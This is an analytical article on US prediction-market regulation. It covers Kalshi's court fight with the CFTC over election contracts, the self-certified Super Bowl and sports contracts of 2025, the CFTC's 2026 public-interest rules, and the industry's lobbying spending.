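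The 2010 exchange on the Senate floor did not help the CFTC either. Judge Cobb gave little weight to one senator's remarks and observed that all the senator's examples were games, which the Special Rule could cover under her definition. Her judgment allowing election contracts therefore left intact the CFTC's power over sports contracts, which Kalshi and others listed soon afterwards.

The judge did not consider whether trading on elections is good or bad for the public, writing that the case was not about "whether the Court likes Kalshi's product". Because the contracts did not involve an enumerated activity, the agency's findings on hedging, false polls and voters' incentives did not affect the outcome.

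### How good was the CFTC's reply?

The CFTC responded in its *Emergency Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and Immediate Interim Relief* (2024), filed with the appeals court on the day the judge's opinion came out. It argued mainly that she had merged two separate requirements. The statute says that a contract must be "based upon" an event and must "involve" an enumerated activity, such as gaming. The CFTC argued that Congress could have used the first phrase alone if it had wanted the event itself to be gaming.

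This is a good point, but it is consistent with Judge Cobb's reading. Under her interpretation, "involve" is still broader than "based upon", since a contract on arms shipments involves war without being based upon one. She disagreed with the agency over whether the activity must be connected with the event or can be connected with the trade.

The CFTC could have answered the judge's war example better. It could have argued that "relate to or entail" is a single meaning, which a contract might satisfy either through its event or through what the trader does. Trading can't amount to war, but it can amount to gambling, so a broad word may apply to the two in different ways. That argument would have answered the charge of inconsistency, but not the charge that the agency's reading had no limit.

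The CFTC answered the second charge by saying it relied only on state laws that express an interest separate from the regulation of trading. A general law against betting on uncertain events would not count, but a law specifically against betting on elections would. This does exclude the snowfall contract, but the statute doesn't make that distinction. Its words are "unlawful under any Federal or State law". Under the CFTC's reading, a single state could expose a whole subject to federal review by banning bets on it, though a federal ban would not have been automatic.

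The agency also had some evidence of ordinary usage. The gaming commissions of Nevada and the Little River Band of Ottawa Indians, a Native American tribe, forbid bookmakers to take bets on elections. Kalshi's own website promoted press coverage of its contracts under phrases such as "Election Gambling". But a gaming regulator can forbid its licensees to take bets on something that isn't a game, and the press coverage shows at most that people call these contracts gambling, while the word Congress used was "gaming".

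Judge Cobb had the stronger argument on the text, mainly because the CFTC never found a limit on its own reading in the statute's words. But her reading, that gaming requires a game, has the odd result that the statute's list allows a public interest review of a wager on a chess match but not of a wager on who will run the country. Few people would think the chess wager needs review more.

### Why the appeals court let trading begin

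Judge Cobb refused to suspend her ruling while the CFTC appealed, and Kalshi would not agree to wait 24 hours. It listed the contracts on 12 September 2024. They traded for about eight hours before the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, halted them while it considered the CFTC's request to keep the ban in force during the appeal.

Three judges refused that request on 2 October. To have a ruling suspended, a party must show that it will probably win the appeal and will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The court also considers the effect on other parties and the public. The CFTC hoped that the seriousness of the legal question would make up for weaker evidence on the rest. Millett (2024), writing for all three judges in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, agreed that the legal question was "close and difficult", but the request had to fail without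 irreparable harm that was "certain and great".

The CFTC's evidence fell well short of that. It worried that people would vote for financial reasons, but voters already consider their own finances, and the agency couldn't show that election markets had changed anyone's vote in the 36 years they had existed. Its one example of a false poll came from July 2017, when an obscure firm published an apparently fake poll that put the musician Kid Rock, who never ran, ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On PredictIt, the price of a contract on a Stabenow win fell that day from 78 cents to 63, then recovered to 70, and she went on to win the election.

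The CFTC also argued that traders might try to move prices for political effect. It pointed to a trader who placed large bets on Mitt Romney in 2012, perhaps to make his campaign look healthier, but other traders had easily spotted the attempt. The judges added that the agency already had its usual tools against manipulation, including subpoenas and criminal penalties, and could refer suspected offences to other agencies such as the Federal Election Commission.

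The opinion is less convincing on what can be concluded from those 36 years. Iowa and PredictIt allowed only small stakes. Someone who knew that the Kid Rock poll was coming could have spent PredictIt's limit of $850 on contracts against Stabenow at 22 cents and sold them at 37, for a profit of about $580 before fees. With $100 million, Kalshi's highest limit, the same trade would have made about $68 million if the market could have absorbed it, which it could not have. Given that gap, a record of little trouble in small markets is weak evidence about the temptation to manipulate a big one. Millett listed the difference in size among the facts of the case but did not return to it when she weighed the harm.

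She also wrote that the CFTC had offered no evidence of market manipulation beyond the Romney trader. But the agency's first filing had described a group of traders on Polymarket who, that same month, bet heavily on Kamala Harris and against Donald Trump, apparently to shift the odds. They failed, as the Romney trader had in 2012, so the example might not have changed the judges' minds.

The standard was hard for the CFTC to meet because evidence of harm from a large, open election market could come only from such a market, and the agency was asking the court to prevent one. The judges said they would be persuaded by evidence that campaigns were urging supporters to buy contracts, that foreigners were getting around Kalshi's restrictions, or that voters were confused about a candidate's real strength. The CFTC could ask again if any such evidence emerged.

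Millett also faulted the CFTC for never using its power to add elections to the Special Rule's list in the seven years since the Kid Rock poll. Judge Cobb had also left that possibility open. But the power was probably less useful than the appeals judges assumed, because it covers only activities that are similar to those already on the list and that the agency finds contrary to the public interest. If Judge Cobb was right that the activity has to be connected with the event and not the bet, the CFTC would have had to declare that elections themselves resemble war or gaming and are contrary to the public interest.

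### How the appeal ended

Trading resumed on 2 October, about five weeks before the election. In December the CFTC told the appeals court that Kalshi had "promptly turned its futures exchange into an online casino" (Keely 2024, *CFTC Tells DC Circ. Election Bets Turned Kalshi Into 'Casino'*).

The commissioners had voted on 9 September to authorise the appeal, three days before Judge Cobb published her reasons. Commissioner Pham voted against it, and *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Request for Authority* (Pham, 2024) calls it a "blank-check authorization" to contest an opinion the judge had not yet published.

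A new panel of the D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on 17 January 2025. Judge Robert Wilkins said that working out the statute made him feel "like a dog chasing its tail", according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, CFTC Face Off Over Political Betting Markets* (2025). *DC Circ. Unsure On Restoring CFTC's Election Betting Ban* (Corso, 2025) reported that the judges seemed hesitant to restore the ban.

The D.C. Circuit never decided the appeal, because the CFTC dropped it in May 2025, under a new administration and with Pham as acting chairman. Judge Cobb's judgment stood, so Kalshi could keep its election contracts. But a district judge's reading of a statute does not bind other courts, and the D.C. Circuit had decided only that the CFTC hadn't proved enough harm to keep the ban in place for a few months. The agency has since come to agree with Cobb about elections. Its June 2026 proposal treats them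 as outside the definition of gaming because they depend on voters' judgment, not on the luck or skill of people taking part in a game, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets* explains.

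## How did sports contracts reach the market without an approval?

In the winter of 2024–25, two exchanges began selling contracts on the Super Bowl after certifying for themselves that the contracts were legal. The CFTC opened a review of the first exchange's contracts and asked it to stop trading. The exchange refused, and the agency never issued a decision. The agency did not review the second exchange's contracts, although it had the power to. Judge Cobb's ruling had put election contracts outside the Special Rule, but her narrow definition of gaming still covered football games.

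### Crypto.com's filing

The first filing came on Thursday 19 December 2024 from Nadex, the exchange that had tried to list election contracts in 2012 and now operated under the name of its owner, Crypto.com. It told the CFTC that it would list a new contract by the following Monday.

*Certification of Commercial Economic Event Contract (Title Event)* (Dan, 2024) describes a contract on "an association's final title event". It first mentions the National Football League on the fourth page, most of the way through, as an example of an association. Each contract paid $100 if the named team won the title, and an ordinary customer could hold up to 2,500, for a maximum payout of $250,000. Dan, the exchange's chief compliance officer, wrote that championships affect businesses and individuals throughout the country, who might want to hedge, but gave no example of anyone who would lose money if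 one finalist beat the other. The exchange redacted the exhibit on why the contract complied with the law.

It certified a second contract the same day, on which town would host a celebration, such as a parade, for the champions. It may have chosen this event because a celebration is not a game. But Judge Cobb had read the Special Rule to cover events related to a listed activity, so the rule probably covered this contract too.

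### A review without a result

On 14 January 2025 the CFTC (2025) announced a 90-day review of both contracts, because they might involve an enumerated activity, and asked the exchange to suspend them. The company refused, according to Bloomberg's *CFTC Reviews Crypto.com Super Bowl Contracts, Seeks Pause* (2025). The review could run until 14 April, nine weeks after the Super Bowl on 9 February, so a prohibition of the title contract at the end of the review would have come after traders had collected their Super Bowl winnings.

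Eight days into the review, Kalshi certified nearly the same contract. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2025), dated 22 January, covers whether a team will win a particular title in professional football, basketball or ice hockey, or in college sport. Kalshi was more open than Crypto.com and filed the contract under "Sports", but it also kept its analysis of hedging and legal compliance confidential. It planned to open trading the next day.

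The CFTC did not open a review of Kalshi's contract, but on 3 February it asked both exchanges to explain how their Super Bowl contracts complied with the rules (Bloomberg, *Crypto.com, Kalshi's Super Bowl Wagers Probed by US Regulator*, 2025). The same day, Robinhood, a brokerage popular with small investors, announced that it would offer Kalshi's Super Bowl contracts. It withdrew the offer a day later because the CFTC had asked it to "not permit customers to access" sports contracts (Devitt, *CFTC Investigates Crypto.com and Kalshi for Super Bowl Event Contracts*, 2025). Robinhood's customers could still use Kalshi directly.

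Also on 3 February, Crypto.com withdrew both contracts under review, the title contract (Nadex, 2024) and the parade contract (Nadex, 2024). Nadex (2025) announced a replacement, the "Contingent Derivatives Contract (Industry Event - Live Presentations - NAICS 711)", which could trade from that day. NAICS 711 is the official industry code that includes the performing arts and spectator sports. The new contract covered any live event that produces "a champion, a title holder or a winner", in the exchange's words (quoted in U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada, *North American Derivatives Exchange, Inc. v. The State of Nevada*, 2025).

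The CFTC therefore had an open review of two contracts that the exchange had withdrawn, and no review of the broader contract that replaced them. It issued no order on any of the three. The Congressional Research Service found in June 2026 that the agency had not opened a review of any event contract under its current leadership. The CFTC's proposal that month included a history of its dealings with prediction markets, which left out the January 2025 review.

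### Why a request was all the agency had

ErisX's football contracts had gone through the same procedure four years earlier, but ErisX withdrew them without offering a substitute, as Crypto.com later did when it withdrew its own. The regulation had not changed, but the exchanges probably expected different outcomes. ErisX faced commissioners who might well have adopted the ban that staff had drafted. By the time Crypto.com received its letter, the CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, had announced that he would step down on 20 January.

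An exchange may start trading a contract one business day after certifying it, and the CFTC does not have to review it. If the agency does, it can ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review, but it conceded in its 2026 proposal that no statute makes the exchange agree, so Crypto.com could refuse. The CFTC accepted that some contracts will trade before it finds them contrary to the public interest, and called this "the inevitable result of the statutory structure". If it prohibits a contract, the exchange has to close out everyone's positions, which is more disruptive the longer the contract has traded and the more people hold it.

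Reviews also take a lot of staff time. In its 2024 proposal, the CFTC estimated that each one takes hundreds of hours, according to a complaint against Kalshi reprinted in the compilation *2026 Membership Book* (2026). Even at 200 hours each, reviewing the 1,600 or so event contracts that exchanges listed in 2025 would take 320,000 hours, a year's work for about 160 people. Only contracts on enumerated activities would need a review, but these include sports contracts.

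The CFTC's stronger tool was to suspend the listings by pursuing the exchanges for false certification. The certifications were arguably false, since Rule 40.11 on its face banned contracts involving gaming. But such a suspension requires the agency to start a formal proceeding, and in October 2025 the Nevada court observed that the CFTC still appeared not to have acted against any exchange over sports contracts.

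### Kalshi's two positions

Kalshi had won the election case with a definition of gaming that covered sport. According to a complaint filed in August 2025 and included in the *2026 Membership Book*, Kalshi argued in that case that Congress had meant to keep sports betting off derivatives exchanges and that contracts on games were generally unlikely to serve any commercial or hedging interest. When judges of the D.C. Circuit asked about sports betting, Kalshi confirmed that its definition included it because "sports are games", according to a letter to the CFTC's acting chairman reprinted in the same book.

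Kalshi lost nothing by making the concession while it sold no sports contracts, and the concession made the definition more persuasive by showing that the Special Rule would still apply to some contracts. On 22 January 2025, five days after the D.C. Circuit heard the CFTC's appeal, Kalshi certified its contract on sports titles.

Kalshi (2025) answered the charge of inconsistency in its December 2025 brief to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that the Commodity Exchange Act bars states from second-guessing whether the products on a licensed exchange are proper derivatives. If so, its concession in the election case concerned what the CFTC may prohibit, and gave the states no power to prohibit anything. A brief by former members of Congress (2025) supports this argument with the history of the Special Rule, which the CFTC administers. According to the brief, Congress specifically expected sports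 betting to fall under that rule. A contract could then be gambling and still be regulated only by the CFTC.

This is coherent as an argument about jurisdiction, because a power to refuse gaming contracts would be pointless if no gaming contract ever came before the agency. It did not persuade the Ninth Circuit (2026), which in August partly upheld an order ending Kalshi's protection from Nevada's gaming regulator.

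Kalshi had told a court that Congress wanted sports contracts kept off these exchanges. It then certified that a Super Bowl contract complied with all the CFTC's regulations, including the one that banned gaming contracts. Kalshi could reply that the regulation went further than the statute, which prohibits a gaming contract only after the CFTC has found it contrary to the public interest. The CFTC took that view itself in 2026, so the listing was at least defensible in law. The Congressional Research Service notes that some prediction markets, and for a time the CFTC, went further and argued in court that sports contracts fall outside the Special Rule altogether. That argument is hard to reconcile with the view that sports are games.

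The CFTC knew from the start that sports contracts might be prohibited. In February 2025 it announced a public roundtable on prediction markets. An item in *Board Book Alerts* that appears to be the notice of that event lists, among the legal issues, the exchanges' own arguments in court that sports contracts are gaming and therefore prohibited.

### From titles to touchdowns

On 7 February 2025, Kalshi certified contracts on which team would win a given event, according to the complaint in the *2026 Membership Book*. It then listed contracts on the rounds of the college basketball championship and the winner of the U.S. Open golf tournament. After warnings from Nevada and the CFTC, Kalshi "greatly expanded its offerings", according to a brief against it in the *Membership Book*.

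On 18 August, shortly before the football season, Kalshi certified contracts on winning margins, total points and touchdown scorers, according to Public Gaming's *Kalshi self-certifies player props and points spreads ahead of football season*. ErisX's contracts on margins and totals, meant only for institutions, had drawn a review within eight days, but Kalshi sold its versions to the general public without a review.

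### What the CFTC said it had not decided

On 30 September 2025, with a government shutdown looming, staff in three CFTC divisions sent exchanges, clearinghouses and brokers an advisory, *Certain Contract Markets* (2025). They warned that state enforcement and lawsuits might force firms to end customers' sports contracts early. They told firms to plan for that, to keep customers informed about the states where the firms operate, and to explain how they would close out positions and return money. The commissioners could have reduced this legal risk, at least on the federal side, by ruling on the contracts.

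According to a footnote, no exchange had asked the CFTC to approve a sports contract, and the CFTC had not approved one. Exchanges had instead self-certified every sports contract then trading. The CFTC had also not determined whether any of these contracts involved gaming or another enumerated activity. Staff also stated that the advisory did not protect anyone from enforcement.

On the day of the advisory, Senators Cortez Masto and Curtis (2025) wrote to the acting chairman that the CFTC's inaction was "implicitly permitting" sports gambling. They also said the law expressly prohibited the agency from allowing contracts that involve gaming. The text of Rule 40.11 did prohibit them, but the statute lets the CFTC decide whether to do so. A court paper in the *Membership Book* instead says the contracts were "deemed approved" because the CFTC had declined to review them, but the advisory's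 footnote contradicts that.

Kalshi could challenge the 2023 ban in court because the CFTC had issued an order, with reasons that a judge could test, but people who object to sports contracts have no such order to challenge. A federal judge in northern California wrote that Kalshi's self-certification "insulates its activities from judicial review", according to the ruling in the *Membership Book*. The Native American tribes that brought that case sued Kalshi directly, as states have done.

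The *Membership Book* quotes a federal court in Maryland, which pointed out that Kalshi could have asked the CFTC for approval first. Kalshi had tried that with its election contracts in 2022 and waited ten months without an answer.

Staff withdrew the advisory on 4 February 2026, the same day the agency withdrew its 2024 proposal to ban sports and election contracts. The CFTC (2026) presented both withdrawals as support for "lawful innovation". The legal risks staff had warned about remained because the cases against the exchanges were continuing.

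### Polymarket returns and the sportsbooks follow

In 2022 the CFTC penalised Polymarket for selling swaps to the public without a licence. Polymarket came back in 2025 by buying QCX, a small licensed exchange that became Polymarket US. The purchase removed the agency's formal objection. The 2022 order had not ruled on the subjects of Polymarket's contracts, so there was no finding against them to overturn.

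CFTC staff then helped Polymarket US with no-action letters, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026). The first excused the exchange from certain rules on reporting swap data, provided that traders put up the full cost of their contracts and did not clear them through another firm. A second letter, on 11 December 2025, lifted the ban on intermediaries, so brokers could bring it customers. Dechert's timeline shows similar relief for several other exchanges, including Aristotle and Bitnomial. These letters dealt with reporting and clearing, not with whether any contract was in the public interest.

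Established firms followed. Robinhood, which had backed out of offering Super Bowl contracts in February, partnered with Kalshi again later in the year and sued Nevada to protect the business. In December the Chicago Mercantile Exchange listed its own sports contracts. It warned at the same time that states might take action against them, as FX News Group's *CME Group issues notice regarding sports-related Event Contract Swaps* reported.

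The Chicago exchange also supplies the markets for DraftKings Predictions and FanDuel Predicts, according to DeFi Rate's *CME, Kalshi Deepen Sports Push With Super Bowl TD Props* (2026). The two companies are the biggest American sportsbooks, and they had good reason to hesitate because they depend on state licences. The September advisory cites a report that Ohio's regulator had warned sportsbooks in August about going too far into sports contracts. But while a sportsbook stayed out, competitors that the states considered unlicensed were selling much the same product in states where it could not operate.

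The Congressional Research Service's count of newly listed event contracts jumped in 2021, Kalshi's first year of trading, when exchanges listed 131. The yearly number stayed near that level until it jumped again in 2025. These figures understate the growth, because one certification can cover many related contracts. Kalshi's filing of 22 January 2025, for example, allows contracts each year on every team and title in the leagues it names.

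Applications for exchange licences rose too, and most came from companies that wanted to run only or mainly prediction markets. In March 2026, the CFTC gave this as one reason for asking the public what new rules it should write.

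## What do the CFTC's 2026 rules allow and forbid?

By law the CFTC has five commissioners, but since September 2025 it has had only one at a time, first Caroline Pham and then the current chairman, Michael Selig. Nominations to other seats are still pending. Selig alone approved every rule and proposal on event contracts that the agency issued in 2026. When the commissioners split over Kalshi in 2023, Summer Mersinger published a dissent on the meaning of "gaming", and Judge Cobb reached a similar view a year later. In 2026 no second commissioner could dissent, so objections to the new rules had to come from outside the commission.

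### From the withdrawal to the June proposal

The agency withdrew its 2024 proposal on 4 February, but the law did not change because the 2011 ban, Rule 40.11, stayed in force. The same month, enforcement staff issued an advisory on inside information, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

The CFTC followed with a request for comment, *Prediction Markets* (2026), on 16 March. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Opens Consultation on Prediction Markets, Weighs New Rules for Event Contracts* reported that an accompanying staff advisory called the exchanges "front-line regulators" and urged them to take the initiative in keeping their markets lawful. The public sent about 3,500 comments, about 300 of them detailed. Selig issued the main proposal on 10 June.

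In June the CFTC proposed replacing the blanket ban with a two-part test, which it adopted on 4 December. The agency first decides whether a contract involves an enumerated activity, such as war or gaming, and if so, whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The final rule keeps the June text's definition of gaming and review timetable, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), so the worked examples that the agency published in June are probably still a good guide.

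### When a contract "involves" an activity

A contract now involves an activity only if an event within that activity decides who gets paid. The final rule keeps this wording, according to the investor newsletter *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026).

The CFTC explained the idea with examples. A contract on whether someone will commit a murder involves unlawful activity, but a contract on whether a court will convict someone of securities fraud does not, because a conviction is a lawful act. A contract on a missile strike against a city involves war, but a contract on whether oil will close above $120 a barrel does not, even if a war pushes the price up. A contract on a player's touchdowns in a football game involves gaming, but a contract on attendance does not, because touchdowns are part of the game and ticket sales are not.

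The June text is narrower than Judge Cobb's reading, which included arms shipments and troop deployments. It covers only "belligerent" activity and leaves out routine deployments and, presumably, arms shipments.

The agency is stricter about loosely worded contracts. If a contract pays out when a foreign leader leaves office by a certain date, an assassination would trigger the payment, so the contract involves assassination. The exchange can avoid this by listing the kinds of departure that count, such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death.

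That redraft stops Yes buyers from profiting from a killing, but it may allow No buyers to. If traders expect the leader to resign, a No contract might cost only 20 cents. If someone kills the leader before then, the leader has not left office in any of the listed ways, so the No contract pays a dollar unless the exchange's terms provide for a refund.

### Why elections are not gaming

The CFTC defines gaming as an activity that has rules, that people typically take part in for recreation or to entertain others, and whose measurable outcomes depend on the participants' luck, skill or athletic ability during the activity. The agency counts professional sports as gaming because the athletes earn their money by entertaining an audience. Chess, poker, roulette and e-sports are also gaming.

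Elections lack the first and last of these features. Countries hold them to choose leaders, and the result depends on voters' judgment, which reflects much that happened before the campaign. The Nobel Prize and the Oscars don't count as gaming for similar reasons. In baseball, a contract on which pitcher will record the most strikeouts in a season involves gaming, but a contract on who will win the Cy Young Award for the best pitcher does not, because journalists vote on the award.

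The CFTC therefore never considers whether an election contract is contrary to the public interest. The exchange must still meet the ordinary requirements, including the ban on contracts that traders can readily manipulate. But if election trading did serious harm in some other way, the CFTC would have to add elections to the list by regulation before it could use the Special Rule against it.

The definition reversed the CFTC's recent position that sports contracts did not involve gaming. O'Boyle (2026) reported that legal experts thought the change was shrewd because it helps the CFTC argue that it regulates these products, which matters in its dispute with the states and tribes.

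### How the agency weighs the public interest

For contracts that do involve an enumerated activity, the agency weighs several factors, none of them decisive alone. It considers whether the prices are useful for hedging or economic decisions, how easily someone could manipulate the contract, how clear its settlement terms are, whether it would tempt people to misuse confidential information, and whether the exchange can police it. Each activity also has its own factors. For example, contracts on specific crimes will very probably fail, but contracts on an area's general crime rate probably won't.

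The usefulness factor is much easier to meet than the economic purpose test that applied before 2000. The CFTC now says that an exchange need not show that people could use a contract for hedging or for setting prices, though such evidence would count strongly in the contract's favour. A contract can also meet the factor if its price can inform decisions made elsewhere. A firm that owns property near a stadium, for instance, might consult the team's contract prices when it decides how to hedge with other instruments. It is hard to think of a contract on human activity whose price couldn't inform somebody's decision, so the factor mainly excludes contracts on random events.

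Under another factor, strong demand for a contract counts in its favour, because the CFTC expects a ban to push traders towards foreign markets that nobody supervises properly. This is a fair concern, but the factor makes a contract harder to prohibit the more people want to trade it. None of the factors concerns how much money customers lose or whether they can stop trading.

### Three contracts

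A contract on which team will win a professional football game involves gaming, because the result of the game decides who gets paid. The CFTC nevertheless thinks such a contract is unlikely to be contrary to the public interest. Many players affect the result, so no player can fix it alone, and one who tried would play differently from usual. The league publishes the score and has its own staff to investigate cheating. The CFTC also expects the exchange to monitor trading, keep insiders from trading and cooperate with the league.

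The agency says its favourable view is not a safe harbour and that it would still weigh every factor. But it takes the same view of contracts on winning margins, progress in a tournament and a player's statistics over a whole game, which make up most of what Kalshi began selling in August 2025. A contract on a high-school game would probably fail, because school sport has few safeguards against cheating and the players are minors.

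The argument about manipulation is weaker for one player's statistics. A player can't guarantee a high total but can guarantee a low one by leaving the game early. The CFTC answers that the exchange would notice the unusual performance. But a fake injury looks much like a real one, and the exchange may have paid the winners before anyone investigates.

A contract on whether a named quarterback will be injured in the game would probably fail. The CFTC gives three reasons: the contract could reward someone for hurting the player, it could encourage leaks of medical information, and a doctor's diagnosis is not objective enough to settle it. But the CFTC applies these reasons only to contracts that settle "solely" on an injury. Someone who plans to hurt the quarterback could instead buy No on whether he will pass for 250 yards, a less direct bet that pays if the injury happens early enough. A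 contract on an injury in training might fall outside the Special Rule, because under the June text, gaming does not include events around games.

A contract on whether the next spin of a roulette wheel will land on red is very likely to fail. An American wheel has 18 red pockets out of 38, so a contract that pays $1 is worth about 47 cents before the spin, and no trader can know anything that would justify a different price. The CFTC objects that such a price provides no information. Contracts on an organised poker tournament can pass, because the players' skill affects who wins.

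This is a reasonable way to decide which prices are informative, but an odd way to protect customers, because it favors contracts on which well-informed traders can beat everyone else over contracts on which everyone has an equal chance.

### Ten days to begin, ninety to decide

If the CFTC wants to review a contract, it must begin within 10 days of the listing, by sending the exchange a written decision that names the activity and the factors of concern. The remaining steps run from the day the exchange receives that notice:

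- By day 15, the head of the CFTC's market oversight division explains the concerns in detail.
- By day 30, the exchange may reply and offer to change the contract.
- By day 60, the division may recommend a decision, with the general counsel's agreement.
- By day 70, the exchange may respond to the recommendation.
- By day 90, the commission may prohibit the contract.

If the commission issues no order by day 90, the contract stays on the market. The commission can extend the review only if the exchange agrees. It can ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review, but the exchange can refuse, as Crypto.com did in 2025.

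The 10-day limit on opening a review may matter more than the 90-day limit. The agency opened its review of Crypto.com's Super Bowl contract about three weeks after the planned listing date, which would be too late under the new rule. At the 2025 rate, exchanges list roughly 44 event contracts every ten days. The June text does not let the commission delegate the decision to open a review, so while there is only one commissioner, that person has to make every such decision within the 10 days.

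The rules improve the procedure somewhat. The CFTC can review similar contracts from several exchanges together, so it no longer has to review one exchange's contract and leave another's alone, as it did with Crypto.com and Kalshi. If it prohibits a contract, it must weigh the factors on both sides and explain any departure from its earlier decisions, which gives the exchange plenty to challenge in court. People who object to a contract that the commission leaves alone still get no such explanation to challenge.

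### Swaps, data and advertising

On 9 October the CFTC issued two measures on what counts as a swap. A final rule, in force since 19 October, excludes bets with licensed sportsbooks and casinos from the definition. A proposed rule would write event contracts into the definition (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). The proposal would cover contracts on sport, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

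The agency needed the exclusion because its own argument would otherwise seem to make ordinary sports bets illegal. If a football contract is a swap because money depends on the game, then a bookmaker's bet on the same game looks like a swap too, and an illegal one, since the bookmaker is not a licensed exchange. The two measures would avoid that result by distinguishing the products according to who sells them. The states object to that distinction, and the courts are still divided over it.

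On 23 November the CFTC approved a rule on data reporting for fully collateralised event contracts, for which traders put up the whole cost in advance (Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reprints the announcement). Staff had previously used no-action letters to excuse several exchanges from the swap reporting rules. According to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026), the exchanges will instead report under the futures rules from 29 January 2027, and they will have to collect data on who their traders are. This data should help with the public interest test, because an exchange can't keep players and referees out of its markets unless it knows who is trading.

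On 3 December the agency proposed limits on how exchanges sell contracts to the public. Gayed lists restrictions on undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds, and paying by credit card. These would provide some of the customer protection that is missing from the public interest factors, but they are only proposals, and they would not change which contracts exchanges may sell.

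The final public interest rule followed the next day. Selig called it a "durable, transparent framework", according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). It cannot take effect before February 2027. Until then, the 2011 ban remains in the regulations, even though exchanges sell sports contracts every day.

The CFTC's wording on contracts about terrorism, assassination and war seems to have changed slightly since June, though neither version bans them. The June text called such contracts "highly likely" to be against the public interest. The CFTC now expects to reject those that settle directly on such events in the "overwhelming majority of cases", according to EconoTimes.

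### The case for the rule and the case against it

The main argument for the rule is that exchanges can now work out in advance how it applies to them. The law firm Cahill notes that the 2011 regulation did not define the activities it banned, and that nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute. CME Group (2026), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, told the CFTC that the terms "involve" and "gaming" had confused the market. According to *Game Plan or Game Changer*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the CFTC expects its definitions to shorten reviews and reduce both disputes over scope and reversals after a contract is on the market.

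The definitions make the first step much clearer. The second step is less predictable because the agency can give each factor whatever weight it likes. But the June examples give exchanges, for the first time, a good idea of what the CFTC thinks of most sports contracts.

The proposal also met fierce opposition from gambling and financial firms in June, according to Marquez (2026) in *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue*. Smiley (2026) found "potent critiques from all sides" in the comments submitted by the 27 July deadline.

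The most serious objection is that harmful contracts may trade while the CFTC reviews them. The accounting firm KPMG also raised this risk in *Prediction Markets CFTC Proposal on Public Interest Determinations* (2026). In DeFi Rate's *CFTC’s Prediction Markets Rule Draws Scrutiny Over Public Interest Gaps*, a critic named Beylin called the 2011 approach "wiser" because it told exchanges in advance not to list contracts on subjects such as war and assassination. Beylin saw no value in giving exchanges the right to list them.

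This complaint matters in practice because a review can end as late as 100 days after a contract is listed. One of the CFTC's own examples of a war contract pays out if a foreign government strikes a certain city within a given quarter, which lasts at most 92 days. If the agency took the full 100 days, such a contract could trade until it expired, and the order prohibiting it would come after the exchange had paid the winners.

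The change also weakens the CFTC's fastest remedy, which is to suspend a listing while it pursues the exchange for false certification. Once the new rule takes effect, an exchange may be able to certify a war contract truthfully, because the rule does not ban the contract until the CFTC has ruled on it.

In the CFTC's defence, it can reasonably read the statute's words "may determine" as requiring it to consider contracts one at a time. An exchange also has little to gain from listing a contract that the CFTC has indicated it will almost certainly prohibit. If the CFTC did so, the exchange would have to close out its customers' positions and justify the listing to the agency that licenses it.

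But the statute's wording also leaves the CFTC a good deal of choice, and the agency has mostly used it to limit itself. It adopted a narrower meaning of "involve" than the court had and gave itself ten days to act. Since it had concluded that contracts on terrorism, assassination and war almost always fail, it could have tried to keep the advance ban for those and judged sports contracts case by case. That would have carried some legal risk, but exchanges would have lost almost no contracts they could otherwise have expected to keep. A later commission that wanted to restore the ban would have to propose a new rule and invite comments, which took Selig about nine months with no other commissioners to persuade.

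## Did courts, lobbying or political ties decide the outcome?

The 2026 rules gave the prediction markets most of what they had asked for. By then the companies had hired a former senator, former congressmen and a former White House deputy chief of staff, and the president's eldest son had a financial interest in both Kalshi and Polymarket. But the dates do not fit well with the idea that the industry bought its rules. A court opened the market for election contracts, self-certification brought sports contracts to market, and the change of administration in January 2025 kept them there. Most of the lobbying came later, when the companies had a large business to defend.

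### Who spent what

Federal law requires lobbyists to report each quarter roughly how much they earned or spent and which parts of the government they contacted. Kalshi's early figures are modest. Legis1, a service that summarises these reports, counted $1.73 million of federal lobbying by the company from 2021 into 2025, including $510,000 to the firm Miller Strategies and $300,000 to the firm of Blanche Lincoln, the former senator who wrote the Special Rule. For much of that time, Kalshi tried and failed to persuade the CFTC to allow its election contracts.

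Lobbying spending rose after sports contracts made the industry rich and controversial. Kalshi and the crypto and gambling companies that had opened their own prediction markets spent at least $1.84 million in the first quarter of 2026, a record and up from $1.1 million a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Prediction Markets Step Up Lobbying to Fight Stricter Rules* (2026). Accounting Today's *Prediction markets step up lobbying to fight stricter rules* puts the industry's annual revenue at $2 billion by December 2025, so lobbying at that rate cost less than half of one percent of revenue.

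The companies' opponents spent more. NOTUS's *Prediction Markets Bet on Lobbying for Policy Wins* gives these figures for the second quarter of 2026:

| Organisation | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | What it wants for sports contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | $500,000 | Federal regulation only |
| Polymarket's parent company | $90,000 | Federal regulation only |
| American Gaming Association (casinos and sportsbooks) | $630,000 | A ban by Congress |
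| FanDuel | $480,000 | State regulation |
| DraftKings | $350,000 | State regulation |

These totals include lobbying on other subjects, and the two sides overlap. FanDuel and DraftKings want the states to regulate sports contracts, but both now run prediction markets themselves. In April 2026 DraftKings, as the owner of a licensed exchange, urged the CFTC not to treat gaming as always contrary to the public interest (Smiley, 2026, *Taking Stock Of The Prediction Market Comments*).

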